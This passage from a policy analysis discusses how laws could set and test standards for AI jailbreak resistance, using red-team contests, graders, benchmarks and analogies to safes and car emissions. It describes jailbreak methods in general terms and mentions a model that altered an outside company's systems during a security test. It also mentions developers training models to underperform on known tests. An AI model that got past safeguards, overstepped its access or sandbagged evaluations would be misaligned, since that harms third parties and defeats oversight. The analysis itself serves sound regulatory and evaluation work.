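MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the law should cover open models anyway. The government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes them, which he considers a mistake because an open model can be as dangerous as a closed one in ordinary use. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version. MacCarthy writes that it would make no sense to test that version less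 rigorously just because anyone will be able to download it.

MacCarthy wants Congress to require safety reviews and ban models that fail them. He gives two answers to the objection that such a ban would be unenforceable. First, governments outlaw guns and copyright infringement even though some people will break the law. Second, most people get large open models from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. A banned model would still be available, but mostly from sources that ordinary companies avoid.

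The second answer is stronger. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, and few people own hardware that can run it, so control over large cloud providers would stop many would-be users. It would not stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group that rents servers abroad. MacCarthy accepts this and proposes cooperation with China, using access to the American market as leverage. The copyright comparison is less encouraging, because people often copy films illegally, and a single copy of a dangerous model could do much more damage than a pirated film.

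His case also depends on a standard that some open models can meet. He calls a ban on open models as such "a terrible idea." An absolute standard that covered open-weight models would amount to a ban on the capable ones. Exempting them would be no better, because the rule would then remove hosted models, which at least have classifiers and monitoring, and keep open models, which have neither.

### If a model cannot be secured, why release it?

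Someone could agree that the rule would halt releases and welcome the halt, instead of treating it as a reason to reject the rule. Suppose a model could help someone start a pandemic, and no developer knows how to stop a determined user from getting that help. The model is no safer just because all developers have the same problem. A drug company whose medicine causes fatal reactions can't ask the regulator for approval on the grounds that no competitor has found a safer version.

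Anthropic has acted on this principle itself. In April it withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, and in its June statement it supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Sacks also relied on Anthropic's warnings about Mythos to defend the order.

A developer might also hold a model back to keep competitors from training on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs. If he is right, releasing Fable with safeguards helped a competitor build a model with far weaker ones. A classifier for harmful requests would not prevent this, because a competitor can learn a lot from harmless answers.

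This reply is most convincing when a single successful attack could do irreversible damage. Goertzel favors open models, but in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing* he concedes the point for biological weapons, because nobody can patch a released pathogen and the attacker has to succeed only once. Software is different in his view, since defenders can detect a break-in, repair the flaw and end up better protected. That is too optimistic about an attack on a hospital or a power grid, where people may die before anyone repairs anything. But the contrast is broadly right, and it explains why a government might accept less jailbreak risk in biology than in coding.

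The reply is much weaker when attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Withholding Fable 5 made little difference to anyone who wanted to repeat what Amazon's researchers had done, since older and cheaper models could do the same, and it deprived defenders of a better tool. A delay can still be worthwhile if someone uses the time before similar models become common, for example to fix the flaws that Mythos had found. That would justify holding back a particular model for months.

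In each of these cases, the reason for withholding the model is the harm it could do. The reply therefore supports banning models that are both dangerous and insecure, but not withdrawing a model because someone got it to write a rude poem. People who want to stop the release of all highly capable models would do better to argue for that openly than to adopt a jailbreak standard that no developer can meet.

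### Could a strict rule force an invention?

American car regulation is the best precedent for requiring what an industry says it can't do. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year. Carmakers had no system ready for mass production, and executives warned that the law could stop them from making cars. Within five years, most new American cars had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases. Anthropic's prediction of a halt is rather like those warnings, and the AI industry solves technical problems far faster than carmakers did.

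Pressure seems to improve safeguards. Anthropic trained its new cybersecurity classifier within three weeks of losing its product, and removed most of the false positives in biology within about two months of launch. If developers' effort explains most of the difference in resistance between models, as AISI thinks, a strict rule could make the developers of less resistant models do more.

The rule might also push developers to try designs that they now consider too slow or expensive. Goertzel proposes one that quarantines the model's answer while separate programs work out what someone could do with it. Some analyze code with formal logic, and others run it in a sealed environment. Any of them can block the answer, and the system treats whatever it can't analyze as a risk. If a user asks it to repair a codebase, it might release the repair and a test but withhold the steps of an attack, or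 first ask the user to prove ownership of the code. Goertzel is promoting his own software, and he admits that the design offers no complete guarantee.

The comparison with cars fails because nobody can show by measurement that a model has no jailbreaks. The car law required a 90% cut in emissions, so an engineer could measure the exhaust, see how far the car was from the limit and know when it had passed.

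Exhaust also doesn't try to get around the converter. Goertzel gives a simple calculation of what attackers can do by persisting. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *Q* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*Q*</sup>

which is close to *Qp* when that product is small. With a success rate of one in 1,000, an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting through. Suppose a developer achieves what the carmakers did and cuts the rate by 90%. The same 3,000 attempts now succeed with a probability of about 26%, but 30,000 attempts bring the chance back to 95%. The improvement has made the attacker's work ten times longer, which is valuable, especially if monitoring catches the attacker in the meantime. It hasn't brought the developer any closer to a guarantee. Real attackers also learn from their failures,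 so they will often need fewer attempts than the formula suggests.

Congress gave the carmakers several years and allowed for an extension, which they got in 1973 along with looser interim limits. The standards did not reach the full 90% cut for both pollutants until the early 1980s, and people kept buying new cars throughout. Anthropic, by contrast, had 90 minutes, according to its own side. Imported cars also had to meet the same limits, whereas an American who dislikes the restrictions on domestic models can download a Chinese one.

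The history therefore supports strict standards with a measurable target and a deadline that developers might meet. An absolute standard has no intermediate target, so a developer that makes jailbreaks a hundred times harder is still in violation, as is one that does nothing. Neither has much reason to invest until compliance seems close.

### One rule, one company

If every capable model violates a rule, officials have to choose whom to enforce it against, and in June they chose Anthropic. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the experts who signed the open letter argued that the company's strongest models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Schneier mentions a British group that found OpenAI's latest public model, which stayed available, to be just as powerful as Mythos.

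Starting with one company is defensible, because regulators never have the staff to pursue every violation at once and it is sensible to begin with the most dangerous product. But if officials chose Anthropic because only its models reached the capability threshold set by Mythos, they could have published that threshold and tested other companies' models against it. Without a published threshold, a competitor couldn't tell whether it was safe from enforcement because its model was weaker, its safeguards were better or it was on good terms with the White House.

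The last possibility worried people across the political spectrum. Masnick (2026), the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, pointed out that investors who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful AI models were now cheering as Trump did it. Adam Thierer, who usually opposes AI regulation and had little sympathy for Anthropic's requests for more of it, still called the order "truly outrageous" in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He urged others to judge it on its merits and not as revenge.

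Selective enforcement leaves a country with some usable AI, which in one sense weakens the argument against an absolute standard. Users could move from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 within minutes. But selective enforcement damages developers' incentives. A company that invites testers, publishes its models' weaknesses and warns the public about their abilities, as Anthropic had done, gives officials more material to use against it than a company that keeps quiet.

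According to Defense One (2026), the signatories of the open letter wanted regulators to make new AI policy through a democratic rule-making process, with advice from industry and academia, and to enforce it transparently, with "appropriate time given to remediate." These procedures would improve almost any rule, but more time wouldn't help developers comply with an absolute ban on jailbreakable models, because all competing models share the fault and nobody knows how to remove it.

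## Deciding what the rule covers and how much resistance it demands

Developers could meet a graded standard, but unlike an absolute ban, it requires its drafter to decide which models need strong safeguards, who is responsible for them, how the law describes them and how much effort a jailbreak must take. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have handled the first three choices quite differently, and none of their main texts sets a minimum effort for a jailbreak.

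### Which models need strong safeguards

The easiest trigger to apply is the amount of computation used in training. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can work out both figures in advance.

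Computation is only a rough guide to danger, though. The Frontier Model Forum points out that more computation doesn't always mean more risk, and a small model can learn a lot from a larger one's answers. The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) sought to address that case by including models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, but the version that replaced it has no such clause.

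Triggers based on a model's capabilities track the danger more closely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that 12 companies had published policies by December 2025, and that nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, which require a company to strengthen its safeguards once tests show that a model has certain abilities.

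For hacking, the Forum found that most thresholds describe a model that either helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out whole attacks by itself. The policies generally don't address how much a model helps highly skilled groups, which may be able to do the most harm. This gap matters for a jailbreak rule because these groups are also the most likely to find a jailbreak.

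The Forum suggests combining the two kinds of trigger. Regulators would use computation as a first filter, then test the remaining models against a reference model to see whether they are materially more capable in the area of concern.

The US government chose a capability trigger but keeps the details secret. Under the June 2, 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model for the tests. But developers have to ask the government whether their models qualify, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat every company alike.

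A capability trigger also needs a definition of the harm it is meant to prevent. California's law covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For weapons of mass destruction, the model only has to give expert-level assistance, but for cyberattacks it has to act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." Amazon's researchers took several manual steps to get their results from Fable 5, so a criminal's attack carried out the same way would probably fall outside the cyberattack clause, however much damage it caused.

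### Dangerous compared with what?

A threshold can describe an absolute ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, or it can describe uplift, which must be measured against a baseline. The companies' policies, as METR and the Forum quoted them in December 2025 and February 2026, use very different baselines.

| Developer | Ability that triggers stronger safeguards | Baseline |
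|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Giving novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Giving people with low to medium resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to add severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | Giving a moderately skilled person material help to find valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation | Other publicly available research or tools |
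| Meta | Breaking into a well-protected corporate network automatically, from start to finish | None in the threshold itself |

OpenAI's baseline stays fixed in 2021, while Amazon's moves whenever someone releases a better tool, so the difference between them grows over time. Suppose 5% of amateurs who attempt some dangerous task succeed with the tools of 2021, and a rule demands strong safeguards only if a model raises the success rate by more than ten percentage points over the best tool already available. Four models are then released in turn, raising the success rate to 13%, 21%, 29% and 37%. None of them triggers the rule, because each adds only eight points to the one before, but together they make success more than seven times as likely. With a baseline fixed in 2021, the second model would have triggered the rule, because its success rate is 16 points above the starting level.

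A baseline that moves with the models already available also lets the least careful developer loosen the rule for everyone. Once an open-weight model can write exploits at a certain level, a jailbreak that unlocks the same level in a guarded model adds nothing over the baseline. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of Moonshot's exploit tasks, may already have raised the baseline in this way.

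Still, there is a good argument for letting the baseline move. If attackers can download an ability for free, blocking it in one product mostly inconveniences defenders, as the security experts argued in June. A fixed baseline gradually comes to require withholding abilities that everyone already has. Such a baseline also becomes hard to measure, because a fair comparison needs test subjects who work without any AI, and search engines and office software now have AI built in.

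California's lawmakers found a compromise, perhaps unintentionally. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model." A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The baseline therefore includes textbooks and websites but not rival chatbots. Anthropic's main defense in June, that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, would not fit this exclusion. The wording may still leave a gap, because it is unclear whether a website where someone has posted a model's answers would count as a separate source.

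The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) limits which models can serve as a baseline, so a careless competitor's release doesn't automatically weaken the standard. A developer gets lighter duties, including an exemption from independent outside testing, if its new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model." The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well, including its architecture and safeguards.

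For theft of a model's weights, however, the same code uses a baseline that moves freely with the capability of downloadable models. Developers need not protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

A drafter could combine these ideas by fixing the baseline on a stated date and requiring a public decision to change it. Officials would then have to say publicly that a dangerous ability had become so common that guarding it was pointless. California's law requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of which models and developers it covers, but the review doesn't have to consider the baseline.

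### Model, service or developer

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a rule that covered only the model would treat them as one product. It would leave out the classifiers, identity checks and monitoring that make Fable 5 much safer to offer to strangers, and would give a company no reason to improve them.

A rule about the service gives credit for all of these. The Standardization Administration of China took this approach in its national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025. It applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the public, whether through a chat window or a programming interface. The company that deals with users is responsible even if it didn't build the model.

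This approach takes more work because one model can support many services. A developer may sell the model through its own app, through cloud companies, and to businesses whose conversations it has agreed not to store. These services can differ in how well they resist misuse, so a test of the consumer app wouldn't be enough to assess the others.

California and New York mainly regulate the developer, which has to write, publish and follow a safety framework. These duties can cover things that no product test reveals, such as how a company uses its models internally. But they also allow a company with thorough documentation to release a poorly guarded product.

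The European code formally applies to models, but it also covers much of the surrounding service. The developer has to judge its safeguards in light of how it releases the model and consider the software that others may build around it. It also has to report the risk twice, once with safeguards in place and once with the model's full abilities elicited.

That double report suggests a reasonable two-part jailbreak rule. Regulators would use the unguarded model to decide whether the rule applies, then judge the resistance of each version of the service that customers receive. Whoever runs the safeguards would be responsible for them. Nobody runs safeguards for an open-weight model, so only the protection inside its weights would count.

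### What the wording requires

The main texts differ most in what a developer has to demonstrate.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Words on safeguards | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | Documented adversarial tests and measures to reduce the risks |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the Act | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | A report on how the safeguards achieve this, their limits, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
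| California's SB 53 | Binding | "Applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks" | A published framework that the company follows, and a summary of the risk assessments for each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Nearly the same as California's, with a description "in detail" | The same, with a fuller explanation |
| US executive order of June 2 | Voluntary program | None | Nothing about safeguards |
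| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | National standard since November 2025 | Refusal rate "not less than 95 percent" | Test results that meet the figure |

In the European code, the amount of resistance required depends on the word "sufficiently," which the code ties to whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer defines acceptable risk in its own framework. The definition must use measurable levels of risk and leave room for error, including the possibility that users get around the safeguards. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. One example would be a new automated attack that finds jailbreaks in minutes.

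A company might argue that experts needed seven hours to break its safeguards and its staff usually notice such attempts within two, so few dangerous amateurs could succeed. Another might argue that one hour is sufficient. The EU's AI Office can reject either argument, but the code sets no figure for judging them. The code requires developers to test their safeguards with at least "state of the art" techniques, which it defines as going beyond best practice, so the testing requirements should become stricter as the field improves. Even full adherence to the code isn't conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act.

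The code is much more specific about the theft of model weights than about jailbreaks. Under the code, companies should protect weights against, among others, a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The code describes no equivalent attacker for jailbreaks.

Article 15 of the AI Act is closer to a direct rule about resistance, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance." The article lists inputs designed to make a model err as one kind of attack. A job applicant who hides instructions in a résumé seems to fit this description well. A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot through a paid account fits less clearly, because the provider has authorized them to use it. The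 article requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so it doesn't require perfect resistance either.

California lets developers set their own level of resistance. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's main duties, requires a large developer to describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards, and then to do what it described. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since those that promise more risk penalties if they fall short. Publication partly offsets that incentive because customers and journalists can compare the promises.

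The section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That could apply to a claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, if the company used an unusually narrow, undisclosed definition of "universal".

New York's legislature originally went further, with a 2025 bill that required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and banned the release of a model that would create such a risk. A developer would be responsible for harm inflicted by someone else only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. Under this test, which resembles ordinary negligence law, a company could release a model that someone might jailbreak, but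 not one with a known, easily fixed weakness that could help someone build a weapon.

Such a rule adapts to new technology without amendment, because what counts as reasonable changes with what competitors achieve. But a company may learn only in court whether its safeguards were good enough. Governor Kathy Hochul raised a similar concern when she signed the bill in December 2025, objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

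Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* close to California's act. They removed the duty to implement appropriate safeguards and the ban on unreasonable risk, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers answered a complaint about vague requirements by removing the requirements instead of defining them. The state's financial regulator received broad power to make rules, so it may still add some detail.

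The federal executive order sets no requirements for safeguards. A developer that joins its voluntary program can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order also states that it doesn't authorize a mandatory license for releasing AI models. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to require a license for Fable 5.

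### China's refusal rates

China's standard comes closest to a numerical rule. A provider prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and updates both sets every month. A tester then draws at least 300 from each set. With samples of exactly 300, the model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer.

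The second limit caps false positives at 5%, so a company can't pass by refusing everything. The American and European texts lack this valuable idea. Many of the questions a model must answer concern China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the cap seems to target chatbots that avoid every sensitive subject.

However, the refusal rate is a weak measure of jailbreak resistance. The standard limits refusals to questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal or unhealthy content, while a jailbreak usually hides its purpose. The refusal test doesn't require testers to disguise the questions, so a model could refuse all 300 in plain form and answer all of them once someone adds a well-known jailbreak. Providers must monitor for malicious inputs, but the standard sets no success rate for that.

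A 95% refusal rate would be low for a dangerous subject. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That risk may be tolerable for insults, but not for instructions to make a pathogen. The refusal questions have to cover 17 types of risk, including subversion, pornography and several kinds of discrimination, but there is no separate category for biological weapons or hacking.

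The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can easily enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### Proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, but they differ on who decides how safe a model must be. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so the officials granting it would in effect decide how much jailbreak resistance is enough.

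The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That standard fits a model that misbehaves on its own better than one that does what a jailbreaker asks. Anthropic's draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), would let the government block a model only after showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Few jailbreaks would meet that test, and Amazon's almost certainly would not.

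### How other fields grade resistance

Safe makers accepted long ago that a skilled person with enough time can open any safe. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, grades burglary-resistant safes under its UL 687 standard. For the TL-15 rating, technicians attack the door with hand tools, drills and other portable electric tools. The safe passes if, after 15 minutes, they have neither opened the door nor cut a six-square-inch hole through it. The TL-30 test lasts 30 minutes and allows stronger cutting tools, and higher classes add torches and explosives. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe.

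An owner can tell from a safe's rating how long an alarm company or the police have to respond. A jeweler can buy a stronger safe than a café owner, and an insurer can require one. AI safeguards work with monitoring in much the same way, since each hour of resistance gives the provider another hour to notice the attack.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because a burglar who has spent 15 minutes on one safe must spend another 15 on the next, while someone who has found a jailbreak can post it online for others to copy. The time a model withstands attack therefore measures only how long it takes to find the jailbreak the first time.

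The Common Criteria is an international system for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Its evaluators assign points to each successful attack based on what the attacker needed to carry it out.

| Factor | Examples of points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 4 for up to a month, 19 for more than six months |
| Skill | 0 for a layperson, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert |
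| Inside knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 11 for the most closely guarded secrets |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited access, 4 for moderately difficult access, 10 for difficult access |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment, 4 for specialized, 7 for custom-made |

The easiest successful attack determines a product's score. The product needs at least 10 points to count as resistant to even the weakest category of attacker, and at least 25 for the highest grade.

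Leading AI safeguards do badly on this scale. The AI Security Institute's biology jailbreak took an expert seven hours. If the expert used only public information, an ordinary account and standard equipment, the attack would score only six points, all for skill. Copying the finished jailbreak would score zero.

Monitoring could raise the figure. If the provider closed suspicious accounts so often that the expert needed dozens, an evaluator might rate access as moderately difficult. That would add four points and bring the system to the lowest passing grade.

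The points are convenient, but they rest on judgment, including the choice to give an expert six points and a custom tool seven. Smart card evaluators have decades of experience to calibrate such numbers, but nobody has comparable experience with AI models.

### A sample threshold

The following threshold is only an illustration and uses round numbers. It combines a time limit like the one for safes, a description of the attacker like the one in the Common Criteria, and a cap on false positives like China's.

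> A company may offer the public a model with dangerous biological abilities if two experts trying to break its safeguards get useful answers to no more than 5 of 20 secret tasks. The experts have 40 hours in total, ordinary accounts, published attack methods and $10,000 of computing. An answer is useful if it contains at least half the detail the model would give without safeguards. The service must also answer at least 98% of a matched set of legitimate biology questions. The result expires after six months, or earlier if the company changes the model or its safeguards.

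Officials could check each part of this rule, and a company that failed would know by how much. But 40 hours may be too demanding. The institute's best published figure for biology is just over seven hours. In Anthropic's test of its newest classifier system, only one participant found a high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours. The system would probably have passed with most pairs of testers and failed with any pair that included that participant.

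A graded standard works like an absolute one if no company can reach the required level. Lawmakers could avoid this by starting near what the best systems already achieve, perhaps six hours, and raising the figure on a published schedule. They could also deliberately set an unreachable level for an ability they consider too dangerous to release, but they should then say so.

Choosing the attacker first and deriving the hours from that would be better. Forty hours is a week's work for one person, which might discourage an amateur but not an intelligence service. A standard based on the thieves in the European code, ten people working for "several months", would be far more demanding. If that means three months of full-time work, they would spend about 4,800 hours in total, roughly as long as participants probably spent attacking Anthropic's first prototype, which was too strict to be practical.

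### How companies could game it

A developer could try to avoid triggering the rule by testing its model halfheartedly and reporting that the dangerous ability is absent, or by training the model to do poorly on known tests. The European code tries to prevent this by requiring evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could.

A company above the trigger that learned the test tasks could train its classifiers on them. With only 20 tasks, a few leaks could change the result, so officials would need a larger pool and regular replacements. The company could also lobby for an easy set of "legitimate" questions. If the set were full of high-school biology, the company could block most professional research questions and still score 98%.

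If the rule applied the five-task cut-off to each technique separately, a developer might also be tempted to leave several narrow jailbreaks in place, each unlocking no more than five tasks. An attacker could then use one after another. The sample therefore counts everything the testers obtain, by any combination of methods.

The choice of testers may affect the result most. Having two experts who are slow to find jailbreaks helps a company pass more than many improvements to its classifier would. The European code suggests minimum qualifications for evaluators, such as a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field, but people with the same qualifications can differ greatly in how well they find jailbreaks.

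### How it could go out of date

The phrase "published attack methods" makes the sample rule stricter whenever someone publishes a better method. If the AI Security Institute's automated technique for finding jailbreaks became public, a service that resisted attack for 40 hours in January might resist for only one hour in March, even if its owner had changed nothing. The six-month expiry limits how long an outdated result stays valid, but a shorter period would require almost constant testing.

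Human hours are also becoming a poor unit. When software does most of the searching, an expert may spend ten minutes starting a program that then makes thousands of attempts. A limit in dollars would measure this effort better, since it can include salaries, accounts and computing. But the computing part would have to fall over time, because the same amount buys more computation every year. If it stayed at $10,000 while the price of computation halved, the safeguards would have to withstand twice as much searching.

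## Testing whether a model meets the requirement

The sample threshold gives testers a definite criterion. A model fails if two experts get useful answers to more than 5 of the 20 secret tasks within 40 hours. But the result depends heavily on which tasks, experts and version of the service officials choose. A pass also doesn't prove that the model resists jailbreaks, because the testers may have missed some that work.

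The AI Security Institute published an outline for such tests in February 2025. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and lists the safeguards it will use. It then gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants outsiders to gather the evidence or at least review it. A regulator could use the same steps but make the final decision itself.

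### The claim and the tasks

AISI recommends restating a ban in a company's usage policy as a claim about the model's safeguards. For example, a ban on cyberattacks would become the claim that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model. The company would also specify which attackers the claim covers and the assumptions behind it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests describing those attackers' skills, tools and resources, then working out which steps of an attack would be hardest for them. Those steps make the best test tasks, since help with an easy step adds little to what the attackers can already do.

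Each task also has to be clearly harmful. The nonprofit FAR.AI created the *ClearHarm* test questions after finding that many questions in older benchmarks were ambiguous, and that some developers' rules allow a model to answer them. A model that answers such a question hasn't necessarily failed. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a later FAR.AI project, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had two specialists rate each of 180 technical requests, and revised those that would look innocent without the stated motive.

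Tasks also vary in difficulty. In Anthropic's first contest, Sharma and colleagues found that some of the ten forbidden questions were much harder to get answered than others, so getting 5 answers out of 20 on one set of tasks may be as hard as getting 10 on another. Officials would have to try new tasks on several existing systems before using them to judge a company.

Keeping the tasks secret until the test begins makes it harder for a developer to prepare for them, but testers work better if they know what a good answer looks like. So Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with the grading criteria, for practice. The quality of submissions improved.

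### Testers, hours and rewards

Testers should be at least as capable as the attackers named in the claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer could recruit such testers. The developer hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a wage plus a bonus for success, and replaces those who do much worse than the others. The contractors may not own shares in the company, because shareholders profit when the model passes. They can use whatever a real attacker could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

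Rewards affect what testers look for. If a narrow jailbreak pays almost as much as a broad one, many testers will stop once they find a narrow one. In its later contests, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, shifted money from narrow jailbreaks to broad ones, and added 5% for each especially detailed answer.

When testers get answers matters as much as how many they get. Clymer and colleagues would plot a curve for each tester, showing how many requests had been answered after each hour of work. Suppose two services both pass the sample rule. On one, the experts get no answers in 40 hours, while on the other they get five in the first hour and no more after that. The second is much more dangerous if those five answers are enough for an attack, but a report that gave only the pass result would not show the difference.

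### Grading the answers

Grading usually means comparing each answer with the one the model would give without safeguards. Software does most of the grading, and it makes mistakes. Timm and colleagues checked their grading software against human judgments of 600 jailbreak attempts. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and a third of the real jailbreaks in biology.

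Such misses can change whether a jailbreak counts as universal, which Timm and colleagues define as working on more than 75% of the requests in a field. If the software's misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and wouldn't count. In biology, even a technique that always worked would score about 67%. They found ten universal biology jailbreaks in an older model, Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be spread that evenly, but the software probably overlooked other universal jailbreaks. Human reviewers should therefore check any result near the cut-off.

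Testers can also fool the grader. Sharma and colleagues found that participants in the first contest mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading instead of getting past the safeguards.

### Testing the service as people use it

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, recommends a separate report for each major version of a service, because the same model can have different safeguards in different products. Each report would include how many harmless requests that version blocks. The paper also notes that current tests concentrate on the model and often leave out access controls and monitoring.

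Account bans are awkward to test because a banned tester can't continue. Clymer and colleagues would let testers keep working, tell them when the provider would have banned them, and add the time needed to get a new account to their total time. A second team would measure how long getting a new account takes by trying to get past the identity checks.

Quick repairs also make testing difficult. If a developer fixes newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, a tester could use one jailbreak to collect every answer before the next repair, while a real attacker might need only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues would therefore run the repair process during the test as soon as the tester had collected as many answers as a real attacker would need in a day.

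A test result applies only to the version tested. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier in August, the model's resistance to jailbreaks and its false positives could both have changed, so a regulator would have had to test both again. New attacks can also make a result obsolete even if the developer changes nothing. AISI lists the discovery of new ways around safeguards as one reason to retest a model.

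### Why an average score is not enough

A benchmark is much cheaper than a team of experts. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes one for jailbreaks. It scores how safely a model responds to ordinary harmful prompts, then scores the model again under a standard set of attacks, such as role-play and encoded text. The difference between the two scores is called the "Resilience Gap." Across 39 text models, the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack.

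Anyone can repeat such a test, and it quickly shows when a developer has neglected jailbreak resistance. But the score averages over many attacks, and an expert needs only one that works. Suppose a benchmark uses 1,000 attacks. If every attack works on 2% of requests to one model, that model scores 98%. If 999 attacks never work on a second model but the other one works on every request, the second model scores 99.9% even though it has a universal jailbreak.

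The attacks are also fixed in advance, while an expert changes approach after each refusal. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. The two models blocked nearly all the attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks came from software that kept revising its attempts. MLCommons's current version tests only single exchanges in English, and the consortium warns that its grading errors are still too frequent for high-stakes decisions.

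Comparing success rates from different tests is even worse, because the tasks, attacks and graders all differ. Microsoft researchers concluded in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the conditions for a fair comparison are rarely met.

FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closer to what a regulator needs because it estimates the cost of finding one universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an experienced tester put together. Finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 by random search cost about $58. They found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

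The tester's experience made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the tester's. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, because they would have cost too much to run on this scale. They therefore present their standard as a minimum. A model that fails it lacks safeguards that competitors already use, but a model that passes may still be insecure. Regulators could use a test like this to reject weak systems cheaply and have their experts test only the rest.

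### What zero successes can prove

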